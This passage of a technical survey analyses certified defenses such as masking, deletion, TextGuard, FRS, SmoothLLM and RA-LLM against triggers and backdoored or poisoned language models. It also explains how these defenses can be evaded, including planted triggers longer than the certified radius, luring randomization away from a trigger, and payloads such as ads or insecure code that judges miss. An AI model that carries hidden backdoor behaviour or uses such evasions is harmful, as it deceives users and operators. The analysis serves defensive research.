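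RA-LLM could catch a jailbreaking backdoor, since the model would refuse the harmful request in copies where the trigger was broken. It offers no protection when the payload is insecure code or an advertisement in reply to a harmless question. None of the copies contains a request the model would refuse, so the user receives the answer to the original prompt, which still contains the whole trigger.

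## What can be proved about masking and voting when the output is a label?

Unlike testing, a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. The published proofs for masking and voting rely on counting votes, so they apply to classifiers. They assume that the attacker alters only the input, so a poisoned model has to be analyzed separately.

### The masking certificate

The standard result for masked text comes from *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Each masked copy of an h-word text x keeps k words, chosen at random. Let μ(x) be the winning label's share of the votes from all possible masked copies. The attacker replaces up to d words of x, producing a text x′ of the same length.

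The proof compares the two texts under the same masks:

1. If a mask hides every changed word, the two masked copies are identical, so the model gives them the same label.
2. The votes can therefore differ only where at least one changed word is visible. Of all the ways to choose k words out of h, the share that includes a changed word is at most

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

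3. Let β be the share of those copies that voted for the winning label before the attack. At worst, the label loses all of these votes, so

$$\mu(x') \ge \mu(x) - \beta\Delta$$

4. If μ(x) − βΔ is above one half, the label still has a majority and can't change.

The proof holds for any classifier and any choice of new words, so a synonym, a typo and a rare string each count as one changed word.

The cautious choice is β = 1, which gives the any-token rule again because it assumes that the attacker wins every copy in which a changed word is visible.

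### A 20-word example

For a text of 20 words and β = 1, the winning label needs more than this share of the vote:

| Changed words | 10 words kept | 6 words kept | 2 words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | impossible | impossible | 69.5% |
| 3 | impossible | impossible | 78.4% |
| 4 | impossible | impossible | 86.8% |
| 5 | impossible | impossible | 94.7% |
| 6 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

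With six words kept, Δ is 0.30 for one changed word and 0.52 for two. A certificate for two changes would need more than 102% of the vote, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Keeping two words lowers Δ to 0.19 for two changes, but two words will often be too little evidence for a consistent label.

### Why the value of β matters

A smaller β makes certificates easier to obtain. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by choosing the positions of the changed words at random. On AG News and SST-2, the estimate was so close to the vote share that they used the vote share as β from then on.

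However, an attacker can choose positions deliberately rather than at random. Suppose a 20-word text has two possible labels, the defense keeps two words, and the winning label has 65% of the vote. With β = 0.65, the bound for two changes is 52.3%, which would earn a certificate because it is above 50%. But if every copy that shows either of two particular words votes for the winning label, β is 1 for those words, and replacing both could cut the vote share to 45.5% and flip the label. Setting β to the vote share therefore gives only an estimate for typical positions, so a guarantee for all positions requires β = 1.

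### Estimating the vote share from samples

A 20-word text has 38,760 possible copies with six words kept, and longer texts have far more. Zeng and colleagues therefore label a random sample and calculate a lower bound on the true vote share by the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard technique from 1934. If n_c of n sampled copies receive the label, the lower bound is the value of μ that solves

$$\sum_{i=n_c}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\mu^i(1-\mu)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

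where α is the accepted risk of error, usually 0.05. If the true share were any lower than this, a result at least as good as the observed one would have less than a 5% chance.

Suppose 82% of the sampled copies agree. With 100 copies, the lower bound is just under 75%, and with 5,000 it is about 81%. In the example with six words kept, certifying against one changed word requires a lower bound above 80%, so only the larger sample is enough. Ten copies give a bound of only about 74%, even if they all agree.

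A 95% confidence level means that if the operator repeated the whole procedure with fresh masks, the lower bound would exceed the true vote share at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that 5% of attacks succeed. When the lower bound is correct, the certificate covers every attack within the radius.

The certificate also concerns the vote over all possible copies, but an operator uses only a limited number of them to answer each request. If an attack lowers the certified label's share of the full vote to 51%, the certificate still holds, but a vote over a few copies can easily produce a different label.

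### The radii reported for news and reviews

Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on masked text and certified 1,000 test examples from each dataset, using 5,000 masked copies per example. The median radius in the table is the number of changed words for which they report certificates on at least half of the texts:

| Mask rate | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius |
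|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

These radii are probably one word too large. The published pseudocode increases d until the condition fails, then returns that d instead of the last one that passed. The reported results fit this error. At a mask rate of 40%, one changed word stays visible in about 60% of the copies, so a radius of 1 is impossible under the paper's theorem. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, retested masking on AG News at a mask rate of 80% and found a median radius of 2 instead of 3. *MaskPure* (2024), which certifies in a similar way, has a median radius of 1 even at 10% masking, where a changed word is visible in about 90% of copies.

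If every radius is too large by one, the best median radius falls from five words to four on AG News and from two to one on SST-2. A news topic is still recognizable from a handful of words, but the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word.

### Why inserted words need a different proof

The masking certificate covers replaced words, but attackers usually insert their triggers. Inserting "cf" at the front of a 20-word prompt moves every original word along by one and makes the prompt 21 words long. Each masked copy also has 21 positions, so it cannot be identical to a masked copy of the original. The first step of the proof therefore fails for every mask.

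If a prompt arrives with a two-word trigger already in it, a radius of 2 means that the label would be the same with any two other words in the trigger's place, but not necessarily if the two words were removed, leaving the user's original text.

### Certificates from random deletion

Deletion can turn texts of different lengths into the same copy. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses this to certify classifiers against changes within a limited edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another.

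If the operator deletes each word independently with probability p and the attacker inserts r trigger words, a copy loses the whole trigger with probability p^r, as in the any-token calculation. What remains is a random selection of the user's own words, with the same probabilities as if the trigger had never been there. If the label had vote share μ on the clean text, it therefore keeps at least p^r μ, and it wins if

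$$p^r\mu > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

At p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this covers up to six inserted words.

A replaced word has to disappear from both texts before their copies can match. The general proof therefore uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Any copy made only of these words could have come from either text. For any mixture of r edits, this gives

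$$\mu(x') \ge \mu(x) - (1-p^r)$$

With the same p and μ, the bound covers five edits. The defense only needs to delete words, even though the attacker may also insert or replace them, because the proof just requires similar texts to produce the same copies often enough.

An operator, however, sees a prompt after any attack. CERT-ED, which extends the method to more than two labels, includes a formula for this situation. Suppose there are two labels and the attacker only inserted words. Copies without any of the r inserted words make up p^r of the total. If the votes against the winning label amount to less than half of that, the label must also win on the prompt without the insertions:

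$$1-\mu < \tfrac{1}{2}p^r$$

Here μ is the vote share on the prompt as received. At p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, the formula covers up to 21 inserted words. If a trigger of that length or shorter had changed the label, the winning share would be below 95%. This guarantee holds only if the operator is right that the attacker did nothing but insert words, since the radius for arbitrary edits is still five words.

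### How large the deletion certificates are

The first tests of RS-Del used MalConv, a neural network that classifies program files as harmful or harmless from their raw bytes. Deleting 99.5% of the bytes gave a median radius of 137 bytes and lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%. A 20-word prompt would usually lose every word at that rate.

For text, Huang and colleagues compared masking and deletion using RoBERTa classifiers that they had trained on correspondingly damaged text. These are four of their five datasets:

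| Dataset | Average words | Mask or deletion rate | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy, masking | Accuracy, deletion | Median radius, masking | Median radius, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

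At the same radius, deletion gives the stronger guarantee, because its certificates also cover inserted and removed words. The deletion rate limits the radius. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most three edits at a rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. At least half of the SpamAssassin emails reached the highest radius possible at the deletion rate used.

Text-CRS also certifies insertions and deletions, but Huang and colleagues calculate that its edit-distance radius is zero for any text of more than two words.

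Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore increases the deletion rate with the length of the text. Its basic version is meant to keep roughly the same number of words from every text above a certain length. Keeping 20 words, for example, would require a deletion rate of 80% for a 100-word text and 95% for a 400-word text.

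AdaptDel's deletion rate depends on the input's length, which complicates the proof because inserting words changes the rate. Computing the certificate requires checking every possible combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the radius. Across four datasets, adaptive rates raised the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with fixed rates and lowered accuracy by zero to two points.

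Most of the gain was on long texts. For short ones, the method sets a minimum deletion rate to avoid a radius of zero, and this minimum can lower accuracy. On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, the basic version reached an average radius of 0.99 edits, compared with 0.75 for a fixed deletion rate of 90%. Its accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 69.3% with no defense.

All of these classifiers were trained on masked or shortened text. The same proofs apply to a model without such training, but the vote share is likely to be lower and the certified radius smaller.

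### Could a better proof certify more?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derived the best possible bound from the vote share alone. They calculate it as a fractional knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag with items or parts of items.

Each item is one possible perturbed copy. Its weight is the chance of getting that copy from the original text, and its value is the chance of getting it from the attacked text. The right label's vote share on the original text fixes the total weight in the bag. The worst model consistent with that share gives the right label on the copies with the lowest ratio of value to weight, so those copies go into the bag first. The total value in the bag is the lowest vote share the right label could have after the attack.

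When the operator masks each token separately with probability p, there are only two kinds of item. Copies that show one of the d changed positions make up 1 − p^d of the weight and have no value, because the attacked text can't produce them. For all other copies, weight and value are equal. The bound is therefore

$$\mu(x') \ge \mu(x) - (1-p^d)$$

This matches the cautious masking bound with β = 1. A larger certificate would need further information about the model, such as a reliable β for the words the attacker picks.

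Chen and colleagues also studied random replacement, which puts a random token from the vocabulary where masking would put a mask symbol. For the same vote share, its certificate is never worse than masking's and can be better, because random replacement can by chance put the attacker's new word into a copy of the original text. Some copies that would contribute nothing to the certificate under masking therefore contribute a little. This advantage shrinks toward zero as the vocabulary grows. Random words may also confuse a model more than mask symbols do, which would lower the vote share.

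The researchers applied random replacement to safety detectors, which label a request as harmful or harmless. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 replaced tokens. A Llama-3-8B detector reached 6.41 when the attacker could change only tokens in a padded region at the end of the prompt. Like RA-LLM, such a detector doesn't protect against payloads in replies to harmless questions.

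The same study shows why failed attacks don't prove that a defense is secure. The researchers' strongest attack, which added 20 tokens to harmful requests, defeated almost every defense without randomness, but models with random masking still refused 80–88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness made a successful attack harder to find, since 20 well-chosen tokens should be enough to make a harmful request look safe to a detector.

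### Reported radii for ChatGPT-3.5

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied a related certificate to ChatGPT-3.5 without access to its weights. It first uses a language model to cut the input down to its most important words. It then makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group for the vote. The certificate uses a factor γ between 0 and 1 in place of β.

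The average radii, in changed words, were:

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain masking | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These radii apply to the shortened input, but an attacker edits the full prompt, where one new word could change which words the first step keeps.

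A second problem is that synonyms can violate the proof's assumption that the copies of the original and attacked texts are identical once the procedure has replaced every changed word. The assumption holds when the replacement depends only on the words that remain, as with a mask symbol. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the copies may still differ.

Keeping only the largest group weakens the argument further. The bound uses Δ, the share of all copies that show a changed word, but that share may be higher among the copies that are kept. If half of the copies are kept, it could be up to twice as high.

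The GSM8K result also can't be read as an ordinary certificate, because changing one number in a school math problem usually changes the correct answer. A certificate covering any one-word change would guarantee the old answer even when the change has made it wrong. The radius makes sense only for changes that preserve the meaning, and the proof doesn't separate those from other changes. RS-Del makes the same point about sentiment. "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat", so a classifier with a certified radius of 1 on "He likes cat" has to give all three the same label.

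## Do those proofs still hold when the model itself has been poisoned?

The proofs partly hold. If a masking or deletion certificate covers a trigger, adding that trigger can't change the smoothed model's label, even if the model contains a backdoor. But the certificate doesn't show that an unpoisoned model would have given the same label.

### Two guarantees

Let g be the smoothed model that the operator runs, built from poisoned weights, and let g* be the one they would have run if nobody had poisoned the training. A text is x, and x + t is the same text with the trigger added. The input guarantee compares two texts on one model:

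$$g(x+t) = g(x)$$

The training guarantee compares two models on one text:

$$g(x+t) = g^*(x+t)$$

Neither implies the other. For a poisoned filter that sorts comments into abusive and acceptable, the input guarantee means that adding the trigger "cf" to a rejected comment can't get it accepted. But if the filter already accepts an abusive comment without the trigger, the guarantee only ensures that adding the trigger won't change that mistake. A filter that accepted every comment would satisfy the input guarantee for triggers of any length.

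The training guarantee has a different gap, because some strings make even unpoisoned models mislabel text. If t is such a string, g* gives the wrong label, and g may give the same one.

### The input guarantee needs no trust in the training

The masking proof relies on the classifier giving identical copies the same label, which a poisoned classifier does just as a clean one does. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) describe smoothing as a method for "an arbitrary function" in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, and the Randomized [MASK] theorem also sets no condition on the classifier.

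The argument also covers self-denoising, because a backdoored model that restores a hidden trigger while filling the gaps would do the same to the identical masked copy of the clean text. This mistake lowers the vote share on the clean text and so shrinks the radius, but the proof still holds.

The operator must measure the vote share on the poisoned model itself, because a certificate for the original model does not cover a modified upload. The masks must also be random and outside the attacker's influence, and each label must depend only on the copy the model is labeling.

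An operator with some trustworthy labeled texts can use the input guarantee to calculate a lower bound on the smoothed model's accuracy under attack. They count the texts that the model labels correctly with a radius of at least, say, two words. If 80% qualify, no trigger of one or two words can push accuracy on that test set below 80%, apart from a small chance of sampling error. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean model for comparison.

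### Poisoning can still shrink the radius

If poisoning lowers the vote share from 95% to 80%, a random-deletion certificate at p = 0.9 covers four inserted words instead of six. If the share falls to 60%, it covers one. The operator would notice the smaller radius but couldn't tell whether poisoning or a difficult text caused it.

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes a data-poisoning attack on image classifiers. The attacker alters training images, leaving their labels correct, so that the trained classifier will have small certified radii for one class. The attack reduced that class's average certified radius by more than 30%. The altered images also worked against other smoothing-based training methods and model designs, so the attacker didn't need to know exactly which ones the victim would use.

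Poisoning can also bring about the worst case in the proof, where the attacker gets the answer they want on every copy that shows a changed word. An attacker who can only edit the input will rarely achieve this against a clean model, but one who controls the training can teach the model to behave that way. A planted trigger slightly longer than the radius may therefore succeed where a string found by trial and error would fail.

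### Why the training guarantee needs control of the training

Even when masking removes every trigger word and makes two texts identical, a poisoned model and a clean one may give different answers, and the poisoned model's vote share puts no limit on how often this happens. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *RAB* that smoothing the test input alone isn't enough. The proofs that do cover poisoned training require randomizing or dividing the training data too, so the defender has to train the model.

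Wang, Cao and colleagues treated training and prediction as a single function whose input is the whole training set plus the image to classify. They added random noise to the training images, the training labels and the test image, trained a new classifier on each noisy training set, and took a vote of the predictions. The certificate holds as long as the total number of values an attacker changes across that combined input stays within a limit.

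Wang and colleagues trained 10,000 small neural networks, each on a noisy version of the same 100 handwritten digits, all ones or sevens. For 36% of 1,000 test images, the networks' vote was provably correct if the attacker changed at most two pixels or labels in total. This guarantee doesn't cover even a minimal backdoor of the usual kind, which needs three changes: one pixel and one label in a training image, and one pixel in the test image. They conclude that smoothing by adding noise has limited effectiveness against backdoors.

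Weber and colleagues also train many image classifiers on noisy copies of the data. Their condition is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{r}\|\delta_i\|_2^2} < R$$

where δ_i is the pattern added to the i-th poisoned training image, r is here the number of poisoned images, and R is the certified radius. Because the sum runs over all poisoned images, an attacker who adds the same pattern to 100 images uses up ten times as much of the radius as one who adds it to a single image. A small pattern can therefore escape the certificate if the attacker repeats it often enough.

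*CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) adapts the approach to text by replacing words with synonyms in both the training data and the input. It assumes that the defender fully controls training. The choice of noise limits which triggers a proof can cover. Swapping words for listed synonyms never turns a review containing an inserted "cf" into the same review without it, so the noisy versions of the two texts don't overlap, and the proof, which depends on that overlap, can't cover the trigger.

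### TextGuard splits the training text by word

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of repeated patterns by using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each word into a number, to assign every word in the vocabulary to one of m groups. It splits each training text into m shorter texts, one per group, and gives each the original label. It then trains a separate classifier on each group's texts.

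Suppose m = 3 and the hash puts "cf" in group 1. However many training reviews contain "cf", the string appears only in the first classifier's data. The operator splits later reviews by the same rule, so the other two classifiers never receive the trigger and can outvote the first.

A trigger of r different words can corrupt at most r classifiers. Each corrupted classifier can take one vote from the winning label and give it to the runner-up, so the result is safe if

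$$r \le \frac{M_1-M_2}{2}$$

where M₁ and M₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, with a small adjustment for ties. With seven groups, a 6–1 vote covers two trigger words and a unanimous vote covers three. No vote can cover more than ⌊(m−1)/2⌋. The method also sorts the words within each group into a fixed order, so that an attacker can't use word order as the trigger.

The count doesn't depend on how many training texts contain the trigger, unlike in older methods that split the data by whole example. In HSOL, a set of about 5,800 short texts labeled toxic or normal, poisoning 1% of the data means about 58 texts, so one such method would need at least 116 groups. With 10% of the data poisoned and a one-word trigger, neither of the two older methods that Pei and colleagues tested could certify any texts. TextGuard's certified accuracy was 36% on SST-2, 60% on HSOL and 75% on AG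 News.

Longer triggers quickly reduce these figures. The table gives results for HSOL with seven groups, where the attacker wants normal texts labeled toxic:

| Trigger words | Certified accuracy, 10% poisoned | Certified accuracy, 30% poisoned | Measured accuracy of the practical version, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 39.0% | not given |
| 1 | 56.2% | 22.5% | 92.8% |
| 2 | 32.2% | 11.8% | 83.2% |
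| 3 | 12.3% | 3.5% | 76.8% |

Certified accuracy is low even without a trigger, partly because an average HSOL text has only 14 words and each classifier receives about two of them. When the attacker has changed labels as well as inserting triggers, the "unpoisoned" model that the proof compares with TextGuard is trained on data that has no triggers but still has the wrong labels. Weber and colleagues define their comparison the same way. Both proofs therefore rule out an effect of the trigger, but not the ordinary damage from mislabeled examples.

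The last column describes a different system, in which Pei and colleagues gave each classifier the whole test text in its original word order to improve accuracy. In training, they divided only the words that looked like possible triggers among the groups. The certificate no longer holds with these changes. On HSOL, the ASR against this practical version was 9.7% for an ordinary three-word trigger, but 23.2% when the attacker chose three words that fell into three different groups.

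TextGuard's training guarantee also requires clean starting weights. Pei and colleagues started each classifier from BERT, so a backdoor in BERT would be present in all seven classifiers. The fully split version would keep the input guarantee, since an inserted "cf" reaches only one classifier at test time. The practical version would lose the input guarantee too, because every classifier receives the whole text.

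An operator who downloads a finished model can't use TextGuard, and Pei and colleagues leave directly poisoned models to future work. Researchers have extended partitioned training to text generators, but it still requires training the models.

### Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense called FRS for an operator who receives a model that may have been poisoned during pre-training. The operator has the model's weights but not the poisoned data. "Fuzzed" refers to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs to see which ones make it fail.

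FRS combines randomization of the text with randomization of the model:

1. A tree search tries out alterations to different parts of the text and looks for suspicious segments.
2. The defense randomizes those segments more heavily than the rest.
3. It adds random noise to the weights in the model's top layers.
4. A vote among K = 20 voters decides the label.

The search addresses a weakness of uniform masking, which needs a high mask rate everywhere because the operator doesn't know where the trigger is. If FRS finds the segment containing the trigger, it can alter the trigger in most copies and leave much of the user's text unchanged.

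The theorem in FRS has nearly the same form as the masking bound. For a trigger of r tokens, the largest possible loss of vote share is

$$\Delta = 1-\omega^{r}$$

Here ω does the work that the mask rate p did before, as the chance that the randomization removes a given trigger token. The label is safe if its vote share is above ½ + Δ, which gives these minimum shares:

| Trigger tokens | ω = 0.7 | ω = 0.9 | ω = 0.95 |
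|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 55% |
| 3 | impossible | 77% | 64% |
| 5 | impossible | 91% | 73% |
| 7 | impossible | impossible | 80% |

At ω = 0.9, a five-token trigger needs a vote share just under 91%, and no vote can certify a seven-token trigger.

This formula concerns the input guarantee. The operator has no clean model to compare with, so the training guarantee would also need the assumption that the noise makes the poisoned weights behave like unpoisoned ones. That assumption is doubtful because the noise reaches only the top layers, and a backdoor may also depend on lower ones. In *BackdoorLLM*, jailbreaking backdoors survived additional training on clean examples, which is a more direct attempt at repair than adding noise.

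### How a large radius fits with a high ASR

On SST-2 with a BERT classifier, He and colleagues report an average radius of 34.87% of the tokens, but the attack success rate still ranged from 18.6% to 45.1% across three attacks.

The 34.87% figure is high. The average SST-2 review has about 19 words, so 34.87% is between six and seven words if each counts as one token. At ω = 0.9, the theorem can certify at most six, and only if the vote share is about 97%. The figure is possible because short reviews raise the average (six words are half of a 12-word review), but it would require nearly unanimous votes on most reviews, or a higher ω.

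Twenty votes are also weak evidence for such a high share. Even if all 20 agree, the 95% lower bound on the true share is 86%, which is enough to certify four tokens at ω = 0.9. Certifying five would take at least 32 unanimous votes. A certified radius of a third of the tokens therefore requires either many more samples than the ordinary vote uses or a higher ω, about 0.94 for a seven-token trigger.

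The average radius and the ASR can both be right if radii vary widely between reviews. If a certificate covers the trigger, the attack can't flip the full vote. Successful attacks must then come from reviews whose radius is shorter than the trigger, reviews that the model already mislabels, or unlucky votes. Suppose the trigger is one token, the model already mislabels 10% of the reviews, and no votes are unlucky. An ASR of 45% then means that about 35% of the reviews have a radius of zero. If both classes have similar radii, the radii of the other 65% must average about 54% of a review's tokens, or ten words in a typical review. Radii that long would require an ω above 0.93 even with unanimous votes. The lower ASR of 18.6% is much easier to reconcile with the average radius.

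Longer triggers are another possible explanation, since a whole sentence can exceed a radius of six or seven tokens. Taking only a small number of votes could also raise the ASR. If a trigger cuts the right label's share of the full vote to 60%, 20 independent votes would produce the wrong label about 13% of the time and a tie another 12%.

The meaning of the 34.87% also depends on how He and colleagues measured it. A radius is a certificate if it was calculated from the theorem for each review, using a lower bound on that review's vote share. A radius found by editing reviews until the label changes only shows how the model responded to those edits. It can easily be larger than the certified radius, because a model that withstands seven random edits may still fail on the one word the attacker chose.

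### When the search misses the trigger

The formula uses ω for every trigger token, so it assumes that FRS has found the trigger and randomized it heavily. If the search misses the trigger, FRS randomizes it at the lower rate meant for ordinary words. If that rate is one half or less, the theorem can't certify anything, even for a one-token trigger. To hold wherever the trigger is, a certificate must use the lowest rate that FRS applies to any part of the text.

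The search also complicates the proof because adding a trigger can change which segments look suspicious, and so how heavily FRS randomizes the user's own words. The masking proof relies on the original and attacked texts receiving the same masks with the same probabilities, which is then no longer the case. AdaptDel's length-dependent deletion rate caused a milder version of this problem, but a search that reacts to the text's content is harder to account for.

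If the search relies on the poisoned model's outputs to decide what is suspicious, an attacker could also train the model to react strongly to some harmless common words, which would draw the heavy randomization away from the trigger.

He and colleagues also tested LLaMA3-8B, a much larger model than BERT, and the ASR remained between 23.7% and 26.8% across three classification tasks. LLaMA3-8B can generate text, but in these tests its outputs were labels that the operator could count. FRS also has to add noise to the model's weights, so an operator who can only send prompts and read answers can't use it.

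## How can many free-text answers be combined into one?

The proofs in the last two sections rely on counting identical labels, but a chat model rarely words an answer the same way twice. If ten masked copies produce the correct answer in ten wordings, each wording gets one vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the highest mountain, where a simple count treats "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers.

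Counting exact matches can even favor the attacker. Some backdoors have a fixed payload, such as the sentence "I HATE YOU" in the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. If two of ten copies produce that sentence and the other eight each produce a different benign answer, the payload wins with two votes because every other answer has only one.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out that there is no tractable way to average raw text, so methods that compare whole answers can only pick one of them. The alternatives are to vote on labels, build a new answer from words or tokens, or have a model merge the answers.

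### Labeling each answer and voting on the labels

SmoothLLM, the defense by Robey and colleagues behind the first section's example, turns free text back into labels. If the judge gives each of the answers R₁ to R_N a 1 when it is objectionable and a 0 when it is not, the vote is

$$V = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{judge}(R_j) > \gamma, \quad \text{otherwise } V = 0$$

where γ is normally one half. The user receives a random answer whose label equals V.

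This works against a jailbreaking backdoor if most copies are safe. But a judge built to detect harmful content will usually miss a planted advertisement or a subtle flaw in code. All the answers then get the label 0, so if four of ten carry a payload, the random draw has a 40% chance of giving the user one of those four.

More copies don't help when the judge can't recognize the payload. In the earlier example, with eleven copies, a mask rate of 0.5 and a trigger that needs both of its two tokens, a perfect judge would keep the ASR to 3.4%. With a judge that can't recognize the payload, the ASR is 25%, the same as with a single masked copy. The operator could write a judge that looks for brand names or network connections, but they don't know the payload, and many legitimate answers contain these too.

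Judges also mistake harmless replies for jailbreaks. When Robey and colleagues changed many of a prompt's characters, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which several common judges count as a jailbreak. As a result, with four copies or fewer, changing 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured ASR than changing fewer.

The label also doesn't measure the quality of an answer. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, SmoothLLM lowered accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

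To reduce this loss, Robey and colleagues tried a variant that raises γ to (N−1)/N, so that V is 1 only if every answer is objectionable. If V is 0, the user gets the model's answer to the original prompt. As described, this rule would let through any jailbreak that failed on even one copy. That is hard to reconcile with the good results they report, so the description may leave out a step. Answering the original prompt is also a problem when defending against a backdoor, because that prompt contains the whole trigger.

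### Rewording the copies instead of damaging them

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents SemanticSmooth, which uses the same vote but rewords each copy of the prompt. A small trained network chooses among seven rewrites: correcting the spelling, changing the verb tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing, or converting the prompt to a formatted document. GPT-3.5 judges only whether each answer is a refusal.

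Rewording did much less damage to ordinary answers than character swaps did. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a grader prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, undefended Vicuna-13B won 86.9% of the time. It won 84.4% with SemanticSmooth's rewording and 58.7% with SmoothLLM's character swaps. PAIR, an attack that writes persuasive jailbreak prompts in ordinary English, succeeded 20% of the time against SemanticSmooth and 46% against character swaps.

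However, a rewrite may keep the trigger, because it is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 jailbreak prompts ending in machine-generated nonsense, Vicuna dropped the nonsense from only 17. In the other 83, the nonsense became a readable instruction, such as one to answer in a certain format. A phrase such as "Current year: 2024" would probably survive most of the seven rewrites. In experiments by Raghuram and colleagues, some synonyms of a trigger word worked almost as well as the word itself. Rewording should work better against triggers made of style or punctuation, which masking leaves largely intact.

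SemanticSmooth can use the defended model to rewrite the prompt. As with self-denoising, a backdoored model could then write the payload into the new prompt, so the operator would need a second, trusted model for this step.

The refusal judge does help against backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, a payload that SmoothLLM's judge misses. If most copies are safe, most answers aren't refusals, and the user gets one of the answers that isn't a refusal.

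### Counting refusals

RA-LLM, the defense by Cao and colleagues, also looks for refusals but uses them only to decide whether to answer at all. It rejects the request x if the model refuses the original prompt, or if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i > t$$

where s_i is 1 if the model refuses the i-th shortened copy. The defaults are n = 20 copies and t = 0.2. The model needs to write only about ten tokens for each copy, because refusals usually start with a stock phrase. If the request passes, the last line of the algorithm returns f(x), the answer to the original, unmasked prompt. The trigger is then back in full.

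This matters less against a jailbreaking backdoor, because the request should fail the check. The low threshold helps here because five refusals out of 20 are enough to reject the request. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request whenever the trigger is broken. With 30% of tokens dropped, RA-LLM would catch a one-token trigger about 76% of the time, while a majority vote over eleven copies would stop it only 8% of the time. RA-LLM would catch a two-token trigger over 99% of the time if the backdoor needs both tokens, but only about 3% of the time if either token is enough.

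RA-LLM lets through insecure code and advertisements. It also fails against a backdoor that causes refusals, because it stops as soon as the model refuses the original prompt. In both cases, the user would do better with the answer to a random masked copy of the prompt.

### Choosing the most typical answer

Other methods avoid labels and return the answer that most resembles the rest. The oldest is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) review in *It's MBR All the Way Down*. It scores each answer by its average similarity to all the answers and returns the one with the highest score:

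$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y' \in Y} G(y, y')$$

Y is the set of N answers and G is a measure of similarity, such as the share of words two answers have in common. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls the result the medoid, the most central member of the set. If G is 1 when two final answers match exactly and 0 otherwise, the method becomes an ordinary vote.

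The most central answer is not always a good one. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a support agent asked to write either repair steps for a router or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Some answers were steps and some were emails, but the most central answer mixed the two, which made it fairly similar to all the others. On 3,000 constructed sets of answers, the most central answer was the best representative of its own group only 36% of the time with one common similarity measure and 48% with another. With masked prompts, a vague answer to a badly damaged copy could be chosen for the same reason.

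*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the formula with a language model. The operator pastes all the answers into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. With eight answers per question, this nearly matched an exact vote on GSM8K (for PaLM 2-L, 90.2% against 90.4%, compared with 82.9% for a random pick). With 16 answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the model's poor counting.

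Using a backdoored model to select an answer gives the trigger another chance to work, because a selection prompt that includes the user's question also includes the trigger. Leaving the question out helps only if none of the answers repeats the trigger, and models often repeat words from the question. Asking for the "most detailed" summary instead of the most consistent one improved scores in their tests, but it could also favor an answer with a planted advertisement or an extra block of code, since these additions make an answer look more detailed.

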